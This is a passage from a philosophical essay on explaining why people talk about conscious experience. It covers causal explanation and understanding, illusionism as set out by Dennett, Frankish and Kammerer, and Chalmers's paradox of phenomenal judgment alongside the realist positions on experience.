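Many things helped cause her remark. A colleague asked a question, light came off the tomato, she had learned the word "neuron" at school, and the nerves to her tongue were working. Craver thinks that a full account of a mechanism should also cover the conditions under which it fails. Someone who understands the nerve impulse should be able to say why tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, prevents it. Likewise, a full account of how she speaks should cover how a dentist's numbing injection would affect her speech. But although the feeling in her tongue helped her make the remark, it is hardly a reason to think that neurons leave out red.

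We can use Woodward's what-if questions to separate the reasons from the other causes. If her tongue were numb, she would write the sentence down. If her colleague had not asked the question, she would say it some other day. If she had never heard of neurons, she might say instead that nothing about her *brain* tells you why red looks like this. But if the signal from her visual system came with a readable record of how the system had produced it, she might no longer think that anything was missing. On the illustrative account above, the lack of such a record is the best candidate for a reason, because supplying one might change her mind about red.

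This way of sorting causes depends on what someone wants to know. A person asking why she spoke up at noon needs to hear about the colleague's question. Craver accepts that people's interests determine what an explanation should include, but he thinks that once they have chosen a question, it is an objective matter which facts bear on the answer.

The philosopher herself would give a different reason. She might say that she can imagine knowing everything about her neurons and still not knowing why red looks as it does. If this thought really leads her to speak, Soares's algorithm would have to include something like it. An algorithm that went straight from the colour signal to the sentence would leave the thought out, even if its output was right. Soares's algorithm would also have to show why the thought convinces her, since another person can have the same thought and dismiss it.

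### Finding the causes and understanding them

We can find out what caused something and still not understand it. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) illustrates this with a four-year-old who asks why snowflakes have six sides. She hears that the reason is the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, which is relevant but means nothing to her. If someone told her that little elves in the clouds make snowflakes and are fond of the number six, she might feel she understood perfectly.

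An emulation is rather like the answer about hydrogen atoms, because it contains the right causes but does little to help the people running it. The explanation "Her soul sees the redness directly" is more like the elves example, because it could satisfy someone without helping them predict anything she will say.

McKilliam distinguishes the feeling of understanding from what the philosopher Henk de Regt calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to use a model to predict and control something. Researchers who knew that the philosopher's colour signal came without a record could predict, without running the emulation, that she would find other colours just as hard to connect with neurons. If smells work the same way, they could predict that she would say something similar about mothballs. They might also think of ways to change her mind.

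McKilliam cites J. D. Trout, who shares Hempel and Oppenheim's distrust of the feeling of understanding and attributes much of that feeling to hindsight and confirmation bias. This is a problem for anyone who studies an algorithm until it makes sense, because a wrong algorithm might come to make sense too. A better check would be to give readers new starting conditions and ask them what the algorithm will output before anyone runs it. If they can't say, they understand it less well than they thought. Correct answers would show only that they understand the algorithm, and someone would still have to compare it with the speaker's brain.

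### Whether an explanation has to fit in one head

Hempel and Oppenheim's account already allowed explanations that no human could follow. Some philosophers of science go further and hold that explanations exist in the world whether or not anyone discovers them. According to McKilliam, philosophers of mind usually also require that an ideal reasoner with unlimited abilities could understand the explanation. Such a reasoner could presumably understand the emulation. Craver, whose view is closer to Bonini's paradox, thinks that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating" to people, and that scientists rightly leave out whatever doesn't matter for their purposes.

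Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate whether an explanation exists from whether anyone has it. An explanation of why she made the remark could exist even if no one ever has it. Soares is asking what would entitle us to say we have one, and that requires somebody to understand it.

One person may not have to understand the whole process. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but for each part there is someone who does, and others can check their work. One group of researchers could understand how the philosopher sees colour, another how she forms sentences, and another how she came to hold her views about the mind. Somebody would still have to know how these fit together to produce the remark about red. Otherwise, the researchers could explain her colour vision and her grammar but not why she thinks neurons leave something out.

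### Thousands of small causes

There might be no neat algorithm to find. Soares admits that the list of reasons "is not particularly small", but he seems to mean a long list of components that work together. The philosopher's remark could instead result from thousands of small, largely unrelated influences, such as a phrase in a novel, a teacher's tone of voice, or a habit of treating nouns as names of things.

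Suppose there are 4,000 of these influences, and each adds 0.001 to the log-odds that she will make the remark when someone raises the subject. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that she makes it divided by the probability that she doesn't. If the log-odds are −3 with none of the influences, they are +1 with all 4,000, and her chance of making the remark rises from about 5 per cent to about 73 per cent. Removing any single influence lowers that chance by only about 0.02 percentage points. Researchers who tested the influences one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered.

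The full list would still give the causes of her remark, and Craver could accept it as an explanation if it described how those causes really worked together. People could also understand the general pattern without remembering the list, just as we can understand that a great many genes each have a small effect on height. But no reader could see from the list why the influences add up to a remark about *red*, or why the same person would be impressed by Mary's Room. The list would be a disappointing answer to Soares's question, but it might be correct.

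Ross thinks that some explanations in neuroscience work by showing that most details don't matter, because systems that differ in those details still behave alike. Her example is a simple mathematical model of how neurons begin to fire, which applies to neurons with different molecular workings. Something similar may be true of people who have read different books but still come to think that an account of neurons leaves out the experience of red. We could look for what their brains have in common by comparing many people, including some who see nothing puzzling about red. It would be much harder to find by analyzing one person's scan.

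### When two systems have the same reasons

Soares says that an algorithm gets it right if its reasons for inventing the Chinese Room are analogous to Searle's, and he admits that this is hard to check directly. "Analogous" is also hard to define. It can't require the same neurons doing the same things, because then no two people would ever say anything for the same reasons. It also has to require more than the same words, because otherwise an actor reading a philosopher's sentence from a script would have the philosopher's reasons.

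Marr's algorithmic level seems a better place to look. One child might work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, while another remembers the answer from a table. Both say 56, but we can tell them apart by asking for 17 × 8, timing them, or looking at their mistakes. We could similarly compare the philosopher with an algorithm by changing corresponding parts of each and seeing whether the remark about red changes or disappears in the same circumstances. Bensinger records a social media exchange in which Bernardo Subercaseux said that if GPT-3 wrote "don't kill me", the best explanation would be that a person was statistically likely to have written this in a similar context. A frightened person would say it for a different reason.

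Even at the algorithmic level, the answer can depend on how finely we describe the reasons. Suppose two philosophers say that an account of neurons leaves out red, one because she was struck by the look of a tomato and the other because he read about Mary's Room and found the argument convincing. In broad terms they have the same reason, since both believe that the physical facts leave something out. In finer detail their reasons differ, and a refutation of Mary's Room might change his mind but not hers. Anyone who claims that an algorithm produces speech "for the same reasons" as the first philosopher therefore has to say which differences they are ignoring. They could ignore how she first came across the idea and still explain why people find it convincing. But if they also ignored whatever makes red seem different from other things she knows about, they would no longer be explaining her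 remark.

Soares thinks a good enough algorithm would explain more than why people talk about experience. Once we saw how running it leads to a mind that experiences redness, in a suitably revised sense of "experience", he thinks we could be confident that we understood experience itself.

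## The view that explaining the speech leaves nothing else to explain

Soares thought that a good enough algorithm would explain experience as well as the talk about it, provided we revised what we mean by "experience". Illusionists want a drastic revision. They hold that once we know how the philosopher's brain produces her belief that a description of neurons leaves out the look of red, and why she says so, there is no look of red left to explain. The sealed output alone doesn't explain why she believes or says this.

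### Recording how things seem

Many illusionists start from Dennett's method of cataloguing what people believe about their own experience without assuming those beliefs are true. He calls it heterophenomenology, because the catalogue describes how things seem to another person.

The researchers would record the philosopher's sentence and enter two beliefs in the catalogue: that the tomato looks a certain way to her, and that nothing about her neurons explains why. They would ask follow-up questions, such as whether she would say the same about green or about a headache. Dennett compares the growing catalogue to what a reader learns from a novel. The reader can say what is true in the story without asking whether any of it happened. Finally, the researchers would use the catalogue, the scan and a record of her surroundings to try to explain why things seem to her as they do.

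The person might object that she can't put the look of red into words. The researchers would add this to their catalogue of her claims. If she is right, they have to explain what she can't describe and why she can't. If she is wrong, they have to explain why she thinks there is something she can't describe.

Dennett gives the speaker complete authority over how things seem to her, but none over what is happening inside her. The researchers must therefore accept that the look of red seems to her to have nothing to do with neurons. But she can be wrong about whether neurons are involved, because that depends on what is happening inside her.

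Dennett thinks psychologists already work this way, although it is an odd way to treat a person. He imagines someone bursting into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, and being asked what it is like to think that the building is burning. In a psychology experiment from 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they rotated one drawing in their imagination. They took longer to answer when the angles were further apart. Practised subjects rotated at about 60 degrees per second, so a difference of 120 degrees took them about a second longer than one of 60. Psychologists would not have needed these timings if they simply believed their subjects. The timings still didn't settle whether people had rotated the drawings in their imagination, because other psychologists proposed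 different explanations for them.

In another kind of experiment, a word flashes on a screen and a patterned rectangle immediately covers it. People say they saw no word. But when asked to complete "fri–", people shown "scared" tend to write "fright", and people shown "cold" tend to write "frigid". They may have seen the word consciously and forgotten it at once, or they may never have been conscious of it. They can't tell which, so a heterophenomenologist records only that there seemed to them to be no word, and leaves the question open until it can be settled using a theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

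In a reply that Dennett quotes, Chalmers agrees that they would both allow the same experiments but says they would interpret the results differently. Chalmers treats a report as fallible evidence of an experience, and he thinks most scientists do too. This seems right as far as it goes, since a researcher could catalogue all of the philosopher's beliefs and then conclude that the philosopher has them because she experiences red. Dennett calls the method the beginning of a science of consciousness, so anyone who thinks nothing remains to be explained beyond the beliefs needs a further argument.

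### A red stripe that isn't there

Dennett (2015) gives an example in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* If you stare at a picture of the American flag in reversed colours and then look at a blank wall, you seem to see red stripes. Nothing on the wall is red, so you may be tempted to conclude that there is a red stripe in your mind.

Dennett thinks the brain only has to judge that a red stripe is there. He imagines a military drone that looks for red crosses so that it won't fire on ambulances. Its camera turns light into strings of digits, and its computer searches the digits for a cross. It doesn't need an internal screen that turns the digits back into colours, and if it had one, it would need a second camera to look at the screen. Likewise, the philosopher's eyes turn light into nerve signals. If her brain then turned these signals into an inner red, it would have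 to turn the red back into nerve signals before she could say anything about it. Dennett concludes that if there were qualia, they would have to be effects of our judgments about them, although we think they are the causes.

The drone is good evidence that a system can detect red and act on it without displaying red to itself. This removes one reason to believe in an inner red, which is that we need it to explain how she can judge colours. But most people think the drone experiences nothing, and they will say that this is how it differs from her.

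### Explaining the trick

The philosopher Keith Frankish gave illusionism its current name. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), he introduces it by asking what we should do if someone seemed to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that they do and revise physics, accept that they do and look for a familiar force that lets them, such as electromagnetism, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it works.

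Frankish sorts theories of consciousness in the same way. Radical realists, including dualists, think experience is real and explaining it requires something new. Conservative realists think it is real and ordinary brain science can explain it. Illusionists think experiences only seem to have felt qualities, and they try to explain why they seem to. Frankish calls this task the illusion problem, which replaces the hard problem.

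Against the radicals, he argues that we shouldn't overhaul science if a modest theory will do, especially on the basis of something as parochial as human introspection. He adds that the feel of a toothache surely helps cause people to go to the dentist, which a non-physical feel couldn't do if only physical things have physical effects. Against the conservatives, he argues that felt qualities seem too strange for any physical account to capture. He thinks this strangeness supports illusionism, because when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it doesn't exist. He also gives a debunking argument that we have less reason to believe in experience if we can explain the belief without assuming that experience exists.

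This view requires that the philosopher could be wrong about whether she has experiences at all. Frankish argues that she could be, because she can think or talk about an experience only if her brain represents it. Someone who had every felt quality but whose brain didn't represent them couldn't notice, remember or mention them. So whatever the philosopher says about red depends on a representation, and representations can be false. She can check a tomato's colour with an instrument, but she has no way besides introspection to check her experience.

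This makes error possible, but does not come close to making it likely. Several things that baffled physicists in 1900, such as the colours of light that hot gases give off, were real. Frankish could answer that anyone with a spectroscope could see those colours, whereas nobody can inspect how red looks to someone else. How much this persuades someone will depend on how certain they already were that the look of red is real.

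Illusionists think introspection responds to something real but misdescribes it. Frankish calls a physical property that introspection mistakes for a felt quality a "quasi-phenomenal property". In the philosopher, it might be the colour signal that arrives without any record of how her visual system computed it. Other illusionists propose different mechanisms. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, for example, proposes that the reports come from the brain's simplified model of its own attention.

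Frankish thinks we should understand everyday remarks about experience much as we understand remarks about fiction, and he doesn't want people to stop making them. Suppose Lucy comes home from *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Nobody on stage was in anguish, and she doesn't mean that the actor's gestures were heart-breaking. She is talking sensibly about a fiction. Frankish thinks scientists should treat everyday remarks about experience as fictions that contain clues about the brain.

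He accepts that, in a technical sense, this makes us all zombies. But he objects to the usual picture of a zombie as having no inner life. He thinks having an inner life consists in representing one's own states to oneself in a certain way, so the philosopher's zombie twin would have as much of an inner life as she does.

### Strong and weak illusionism

Frankish's view is strong illusionism, which says that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. Weak illusionism says that it exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. A weak illusionist would agree with the philosopher that red looks like something to her, and would say she is mistaken only in thinking that this look is private, indescribable or non-physical. A strong illusionist would deny that there is a look at all.

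Chalmers argues that only the strong form dissolves the hard problem. Raising the problem requires only the assumption that there is something it is like to be us, which weak illusionists accept. Suppose they persuade the philosopher that the look of red is physical and that she could in principle describe it completely. She can still ask why her brain activity comes with any look at all. Strong illusionists deny that there is anything it is like to be us, so on their view there is no experience left to explain.

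Frankish reaches a similar conclusion by asking weak illusionists what remains of the look of red once they have taken away its privacy, its indescribability and the other special features they deny. If all that remains is whatever makes a person *think* that red has a look, they are strong illusionists without admitting it. Otherwise, they need to say what else remains, and he doubts that anyone can identify something that brain science could explain.

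The strong form is therefore unusually well respected among people who reject it. Chalmers, for instance, has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

### Why nobody corrects her about how red looks

If the philosopher says that a dress is yellow, someone can take her outside and show her that the shop lighting misled her. But nobody will try to correct her if she says only that it *seems* yellow to her. The traditional explanation, which illusionists need to replace, is that she is directly aware of a yellow quality in her own mind and can't be wrong about it.

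Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, first tries to weaken the traditional explanation. In experiments on change blindness, people often fail to notice a large change in a picture if the screen flickers as it happens. Suppose a car in the picture turns from red to green and the viewer doesn't notice. If the viewer's qualia also turned green, then people can be wrong about their own qualia. If the qualia stayed red until the viewer noticed, they can't be what enables people to notice colours. This is awkward for anyone who thinks we know all our qualia infallibly, but less so for someone who claims certainty only about the experiences they are attending to, since the viewer wasn't attending to the car's colour.

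In place of qualia, Frankish adopts Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame. The brain soon drops most of the information that reaches the senses, but some of it spreads and affects belief, memory, emotion, speech and even heartbeat. Frankish holds that the experience of red consists of all these reactions together and is not a further thing they produce. The brain also keeps a rough outline of its reactions, which lets people compare them and tell one another about them, so not everyone has to taste a fruit to learn that it is bitter. Because the outline omits nearly all the detail, a very complicated reaction seems to be a simple quality that no one can describe. If this is right, it partly explains why the philosopher thinks her neurons have nothing to do with it.

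This account also lets Frankish explain a speaker's authority about how things seem to her. Part of her reaction to red things is a readiness to think and say that they seem red, so when she sincerely says this, she displays part of what she is reporting. Frankish compares this to a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off.

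But such an alarm can still be wrong about whether there is a fire. Similarly, Frankish's account protects "This seems red to me" from error but not "Nothing about my neurons tells you why", because the second remark goes well beyond reporting her reaction. Even the first is only partly protected, since her readiness to say that something seems red is only one of the many reactions that make up the experience. She could presumably say it sincerely while some of the others were missing.

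### One word for many processes

Brian Tomasik, who writes about consciousness on his website Reducing Suffering, reaches a similar conclusion from how the word "consciousness" is used. He regards it as a loose, high-level word for many processes, like "life". Biologists can disagree about whether a virus is alive while agreeing about everything it does, and none of them thinks that life is an additional ingredient. Similarly, once someone has described the voters, the ballots and the count, it would be strange to ask what else the election consists of.

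On this view, the researchers could know everything about their emulation of the philosopher and still disagree about whether to call it conscious, because the word has no exact boundary. Tomasik thinks it is partly up to us where to draw one.

Unlike Frankish, he answers the charge of denying consciousness by telling the objector that of course they are conscious, but that they may be wrong about what being conscious consists of, just as people can be wrong about what a rock is made of. He also thinks the two answers differ only in wording, since we can either use the word "consciousness" for certain brain functions or let philosophers keep it for their special inner quality and say that nothing has that quality.

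The first choice of wording faces a difficulty that Chalmers takes from Thomas Nagel. If "conscious" simply meant "performing such-and-such functions", the hard problem would be the same question as the easy ones, and it is hard to see why anyone would find it more troubling, as the philosopher does. Tomasik can reply that she must then mean something else by the word, and that what she means doesn't exist. But the comparison with life won't persuade her, since she thinks experience is the one case in which explaining all the functions leaves something out.

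### Two camps

People who argue about consciousness often can't agree on what they disagree about. In the LessWrong post *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, Rafael Harth thinks this is because people fall into two camps with different beliefs about what a theory has to explain.

Suppose your friend John says he has a headache. He might be lying to get rid of you, so strictly speaking you only have to explain why he *says* he has one. Both camps accept this, but they disagree about what you have to explain when the headache is yours. People in Camp 1 treat their own claims as they would John's, so they have to explain little more than why they claim to have a headache. Harth says "little more" because a short report leaves out much of what a person can tell about their own state. People in Camp 2 say they have to explain the headache itself, because they are directly aware of it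 and can't be wrong that it exists.

This accounts for a familiar stalemate. When the philosopher says it is obvious that red looks like something, a listener from Camp 1 hears another report and wonders what caused it. When he explains the cause, the philosopher thinks he has changed the subject. Harth quotes Chalmers's account of trying hard to convince himself that experience was an illusion. Chalmers gave up because he found himself "absorbed in an orange sensation" and thought something was plainly going on. Camp 1 treats this as a fact about Chalmers, while Camp 2 treats it as an observation that any theory must fit.

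In Camp 1, consciousness is whatever brain activity produces a unified story and the reports about it, and its boundaries may be vague. In Camp 2, it is something definite that a theory could locate precisely in the brain. People in Camp 1 don't have to believe every machine that says it is conscious. Harth points out that a programmer can make a primitive chatbot say anything, and that people in this camp care about how a system is organised inside.

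Harth bases this diagnosis on reading many online arguments and illustrates it with an invented one, so it is an informed impression. Some people don't fit neatly into either camp. Dennett presents heterophenomenology as a neutral method that both sides can use to collect data, but Harth treats it as a statement of Camp 1's position, since Dennett would have researchers apply it even to themselves. The diagnosis also can't show which camp is right, and Harth estimates that attempts to convert the other side succeed about 0 per cent of the time.

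### Whether an illusion is itself an experience

When a straight stick looks bent in water, you still have an experience of something bent. Many people conclude that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience, and that illusionism therefore refutes itself. John Searle's version of the argument is that, with consciousness, the appearance is the reality.

Frankish replies that "seem" has two meanings here. If seeming to experience red means having an experience with a certain feel, then nobody can seem to have it without having it. Illusionists mean that a person's brain represents her as having such an experience, which it could do when she has none. In his 2025 chapter, Frankish first supposes that there really is a show of qualia in her mind. It would have effects, including her firm belief that she was watching it. He then asks readers to imagine all those effects without the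 show.

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, makes the objection harder to answer. She accepts weak illusionism but thinks we can know that strong illusionism is false without doing any experiments. On her account, when someone attends to the look of red and thinks "this", the experience is part of the thought, much as a tailor's sample is a piece of the cloth it stands for. Someone who thinks "I am aware of what appears to be this, but it doesn't exist" therefore has to use the experience they are denying.

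Balog also asks how a brain could represent a quality that nothing has ever had. We can make up unicorns because we have seen horses and horns, but the look of red doesn't seem to be assembled from anything. Frankish suggests that such a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, which Balog considers hand-waving. He also suggests, though she doesn't discuss it in this complaint, that the philosopher might combine a general idea of a simple and private inner quality with an ability to recognise a certain state of her visual system. When she says "this", she would then be like a gullible guest at a séance who points at something and says "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest is pointing at something real and has a meaningful idea of ectoplasm, even though ectoplasm doesn't exist.

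The simple objection fails because it assumes that anything that seems to be so must seem so *in experience*, which illusionists deny. Balog's version depends on her claim that thoughts about experience contain experiences, which illusionists also deny. But she is right that they need to explain how the representation gets its content, and Frankish agrees that this will be a major challenge.

Some critics say that experience is a datum, and that a theory which leaves it out has ignored the evidence. Frankish answers that our access to experience would then have to exclude all error, which no causal process in a brain could guarantee. If the speaker had some other, infallible contact with her experience, the certainty it gave her couldn't be what made her say the sentence about red, because speech depends on fallible representations.

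### Why illusionism is so hard to believe

Philosophers have called illusionism "crazy", "absurd" and "obviously false". Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, argues that illusionists must explain this reaction too, as part of explaining why the illusion is so peculiarly strong that people can hardly believe it is one. He calls this the illusion meta-problem and does not intend it as a refutation of illusionism.

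His later paper *The illusion of conscious experience* contrasts it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. After measuring the lines, most people readily accept that they were seeing an illusion, although the lines still look unequal. Hardly anyone can accept that their experience is an illusion. Our greater certainty about experience doesn't seem to be the only reason. Kammerer points out that he is extremely sure he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He can't form a clear idea of what it would be to seem to experience red without experiencing it.

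We can make sense of smaller mistakes about experience. Kammerer discusses an example in which fraternity members blindfold a student and tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat. They touch his neck with an icicle, and for a moment he thinks he is in pain. We can easily suppose that he misjudged a feeling of cold, but it is much harder to suppose that he felt no pain even though everything in his mind was exactly as if he were in pain.

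An illusionist who solved this problem could say that people are bound to find the theory incredible, so their incredulity doesn't count against it. Kammerer adds that this works only if there are good independent reasons to accept the theory. This condition matters because realists can also explain the incredulity, by saying that people find illusionism incredible because they have experiences and know that they do.

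Kammerer thinks that the illusionist theories he examines, including Graziano's, don't solve the problem. He proposes that introspection relies on our everyday theory of the mind, which gives experiences a special status as evidence. This might produce the difficulty, because if our ordinary idea of being deceived by an appearance already includes having an experience, then "experience is a deceptive appearance" will sound like a contradiction even if it is true. If these everyday ideas vary between people, those with different ones should find illusionism easier to entertain, and psychologists could look for such people.

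The philosopher will presumably find it absurd when an illusionist colleague tells her that red doesn't look like anything. She will point at the tomato and say that it looks like *this*. A perfect model will have predicted that remark too. To explain it, the illusionist would need to find what in the philosopher's brain makes the idea so hard for her to take seriously. He could test his answer by changing that part in an emulation of her brain and seeing whether the emulation begins to take the idea seriously.

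## The view that experience still needs explaining

Suppose the illusionist colleague explains every step between the tomato and the philosopher's sentence about red, including what makes his theory so hard for her to take seriously. She checks his work and finds no mistakes. She might then say that she knows why she talks about red as she does, but that he still hasn't told her why red looks like anything. Realists about experience think she would be right. Some of them think experience is a brain process, and others think it isn't physical at all.

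In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers contrasts belief in experience with belief in gods. Atheists can explain belief in gods without assuming that any exist, for instance by pointing to people's insecurity and to persuasive but faulty arguments. This weakens the case for gods, because people believed in them largely to explain something else, such as the apparent design of nature. Similarly, if we can explain lights in the sky without UFOs, we lose our reason to believe in UFOs. But Chalmers says nobody came to believe in experience because it explained something else. In his view, experience is one of the things we wanted to explain, so it still needs explaining even if we can explain everything else without it.

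Chalmers feels the appeal of the idea that explaining our judgments about experience is enough, but calls it "satisfying only for about half a minute". After that, he looks at a red rose and wonders why he experiences it the way he does. He accepts that brain science might explain this wondering, and might even explain why he thinks experience needs explaining. He admits that his position could look like stubbornness. He also mentions informal surveys of academics and students that favored his view by two or three to one.

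### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Realists who accept ordinary physics face an awkward problem, which Chalmers sets out as a conflict between four claims:

1. Every physical event has a physical explanation, apart from a little quantum chance.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts don't logically settle whether anyone is conscious, since we can coherently imagine zombies.
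4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that physical science can explain why the philosopher judges and says that she is conscious. If the third is also true, this explanation neither refers to experience nor implies that she has any. Her experience then seems irrelevant to why she says she has it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she knows about it. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

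How troubling this is depends on what she says. If she says "That's red!", she is talking about the tomato, and we can explain her remark by the fact that her visual system registered its colour. But she might talk about experience itself and say "I'm having a red sensation now" or "Sensations are mysterious". One reason astronomers say there are stars is that there are stars, and we would likewise expect her experience to be part of the reason she says she has it.

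Someone might object that this argument would make almost everything irrelevant. An explanation that mentions only neurons doesn't mention memory either, but nobody concludes that memory has nothing to do with what we say. Chalmers replies that facts about memory follow from facts about neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons already covers memory. Similarly, explaining a man's wish for female company by saying that he is male and unmarried doesn't show that his being a bachelor is irrelevant. On Chalmers's view, facts about experience don't follow from facts about neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't automatically cover them.

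Philosophers can avoid the paradox by rejecting one of the claims. Those who think a non-physical mind moves the body reject the first, those who define consciousness by what it does reject the third, and strong illusionists reject the fourth. In 1996 Chalmers accepted all four and argued that we could learn to live with the combination.

### The coherence test

In his 1990 paper *Consciousness and Cognition*, Chalmers observed that if physics can explain everything we say, then two thousand years of debate about mind and body would have gone exactly the same way without experience, assuming its absence is possible. He never published the paper because he was never quite happy with it, and he later called parts of it unsatisfactory, especially the positive theory at the end. But it contains a useful test for theories of consciousness. A completed theory has to explain both why we are conscious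 and why we say and think that we are, and the two explanations must cohere.

Suppose someone claimed that a mineral in the philosopher's bones makes her conscious. Brain science might explain why she talks about red, but the mineral would play no part in that explanation. If the claim were true, she would be right about being conscious only by a remarkable accident. Chalmers admits he can't prove that the correct theory will pass his test. But he thinks that if it failed, what we say about consciousness would be so unreliable that we might as well join those who call the mystery an illusion.

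Chalmers used the test against the idea that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biochemistry. A silicon copy of the philosopher's brain whose parts affect one another just as her neurons do would make the same remark about red, so the remark seems to depend on how the parts interact and not on what they are made of. If consciousness depended on the chemistry, what makes her talk about consciousness would have little to do with what makes her conscious. Functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, explains the talk better. But he says functionalists assert that the right interactions produce experience without explaining why.

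In his later work on the meta-problem, Chalmers asks more narrowly how the mechanism a theory names as the basis of consciousness helps bring about our judgments about consciousness. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies this basis with integration, a measure of how tightly a system combines information. According to the theory, any system that scores high on integration could have a simulated counterpart that performs the same computation and scores zero. An emulation of the philosopher might be such a counterpart, and it would still complain that an explanation in terms of neurons leaves out how red looks. This is at least some reason to doubt that integration makes the philosopher conscious, though Chalmers says the theory's defenders have several ways to respond.

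Chalmers never defined coherence exactly and preferred to apply it case by case, so the test works better for raising doubts about a theory than for refuting it.

### Four routes from the tomato to the sentence

Let P be the activity in the philosopher's visual system when she looks at the tomato, E her experience of red, J her judgment that neurons leave something out, and S the sentence she says. Realists disagree about where E belongs:

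- Interactionism: P → E → J → S.
- Correlationism: P → J → S. E accompanies P but has no effect on J or S.
- Realizationism: P → J → S. E carries out part of this process.
- Identity: P → J → S. E is P, or some other activity in her brain.

### Interactionism

Interactionists think experience is nonphysical and changes what the brain does. Descartes thought the mind acted on the brain through the pineal gland, and some modern interactionists think it acts through quantum events. Elitzur argued for interactionism from the fact that people talk about consciousness at all, and inferred that the laws of physics must be incomplete.

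If he is right, an emulation based only on the known laws of physics could go wrong wherever experience made a difference. It might output a different remark about the tomato, or reach a point where the laws didn't determine what happens next. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers suggests a way to test, in principle, one version of interactionism, in which the mind decides events that quantum mechanics treats as random. Researchers would simulate a brain and use a truly random process to decide those events. If the mind normally guides them, the simulated person should behave less rationally and stop making remarks like "I am seeing red now". Chalmers thinks this result is very unlikely.

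But interactionism doesn't rule out a perfect predictor. If the philosopher's non-physical mind carries out a computation and passes the result to her neurons, researchers who worked out the computation could add it to their model. Or suppose experience triggers certain quantum events, but always with the probabilities physicists already use. A purely physical model would then give the right probabilities for her sentence, and nobody could tell from its success that experience had done anything. Perfect prediction would be impossible only if the effects of experience followed no pattern that a model could capture.

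Where prediction succeeds, the model's explanation would be good but incomplete, because it wouldn't mention that experience was causing the speech. Chalmers argues that interactionists therefore face the same paradox as everyone else. He considers the suggestion that non-physical units called "psychons" act on neurons and are where experience occurs. We could describe everything psychons do to neurons and to one another without saying that they feel anything. An interactionist could reply that psychons consist entirely of experience, so any description of what they do is about experience, whether or not it uses the word. This reply is reasonable, but a realizationist can say the same about ordinary neurons without changing physics.

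### Correlationism

Correlationists accept that physics explains everything the philosopher says, and hold that experience accompanies her brain activity without affecting it. This is a form of epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that Stout found incredible. On this view, a perfect predictor is possible, and if it shows how her speech comes about, it explains the speech completely. But it leaves out her experience and the laws that connect experiences with brain states. Researchers would have to discover those laws separately, and Chalmers thinks they might be as basic as the laws of physics.

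Correlationism has two versions. In one, the philosopher experiences red only when she makes some judgment about her experience, or when similar processes occur. In the other, the experience accompanies activity in her visual system, whether or not she thinks about it. Chalmers prefers the second, under which she can experience the red of a traffic light while thinking about something else.

Chalmers thinks a correlationist can explain why it seems obvious to most people that pain makes them pull their hand out of a flame. We notice the pain and the hand moving, but not the brain activity that produces both, so we conclude that one causes the other. Even if the philosopher wouldn't have said her sentence without experiencing red, that could be because her brain would have been in a different state, so it doesn't show that the experience caused the sentence. Similarly, one identical twin's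 hair colour is a good guide to the other's but doesn't cause it.

The explanation seems adequate for flames but is harder to accept for the sentence about red, because the philosopher is trying to describe the experience that supposedly has no influence on her words. Critics say her words could then be true only by coincidence. A correlationist can answer that the laws connecting brain states with experience make her words true, but it may still seem lucky that the laws do this.

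### Realizationism

Realizationists agree that one can explain the philosopher's sentence without mentioning experience, but they think experience still helps cause it. Similarly, neurons carry out a computation even though one can describe the computation without mentioning them. Chalmers gives another example, in which a physicist explains your belief that there is a table in front of you in terms of particles and light, without mentioning the table. The table still caused your belief, because it is made of those particles.

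The panpsychist version starts from Bertrand Russell's observation that physics describes how particles affect one another but not what they are like in themselves. To say that a particle has a certain mass, for instance, is to say how it accelerates when forces act on it. Panpsychists suggest that particles in themselves have a very simple form of experience, and a related view is that they have a simpler property that can add up to experience. Every physical step between the tomato and the sentence would then involve such properties, and the experience of red would be among the causes of what she says.

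Other versions don't require particles to have experience. Some materialists might say that experience is a biological process that carries out the brain's computations. In the version that attracts Chalmers, experience carries out the process that makes information in the brain available for speech, reasoning and the control of action.

On all these views, a perfect predictor is possible and its explanation could be correct, but it omits the nature of the thing that carries out the process. The researchers could know how every part of the philosopher's brain affects the others without knowing that some of those parts, or all of them together, involve an experience of red.

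This seems a more comfortable position than correlationism, and Chalmers now thinks it the most promising one for realists, but nobody has worked it out in detail. Panpsychists need to solve the combination problem, which is to explain how countless tiny experiences combine into one person's experience of a tomato. They also have to show how the combined experience, and not just the tiny ones, leads her to talk about red. And if something other than experience could have carried out the same process, the structure of the process may seem to explain her words, rather than the experience. Chalmers mentions that a proposal by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch might help. She holds that experiences are by nature powers to cause things. On a strong form of her view, nothing else could play certain roles that experience plays in the brain.

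### Experience as a brain process

Many materialists are realists too. They say that the philosopher's experience of red simply is some activity in her brain, so it causes her sentence just as other brain activity does. On this view, a perfect predictor is possible, and a full physical explanation of her speech includes every cause, omitting only one way of thinking about one of them.

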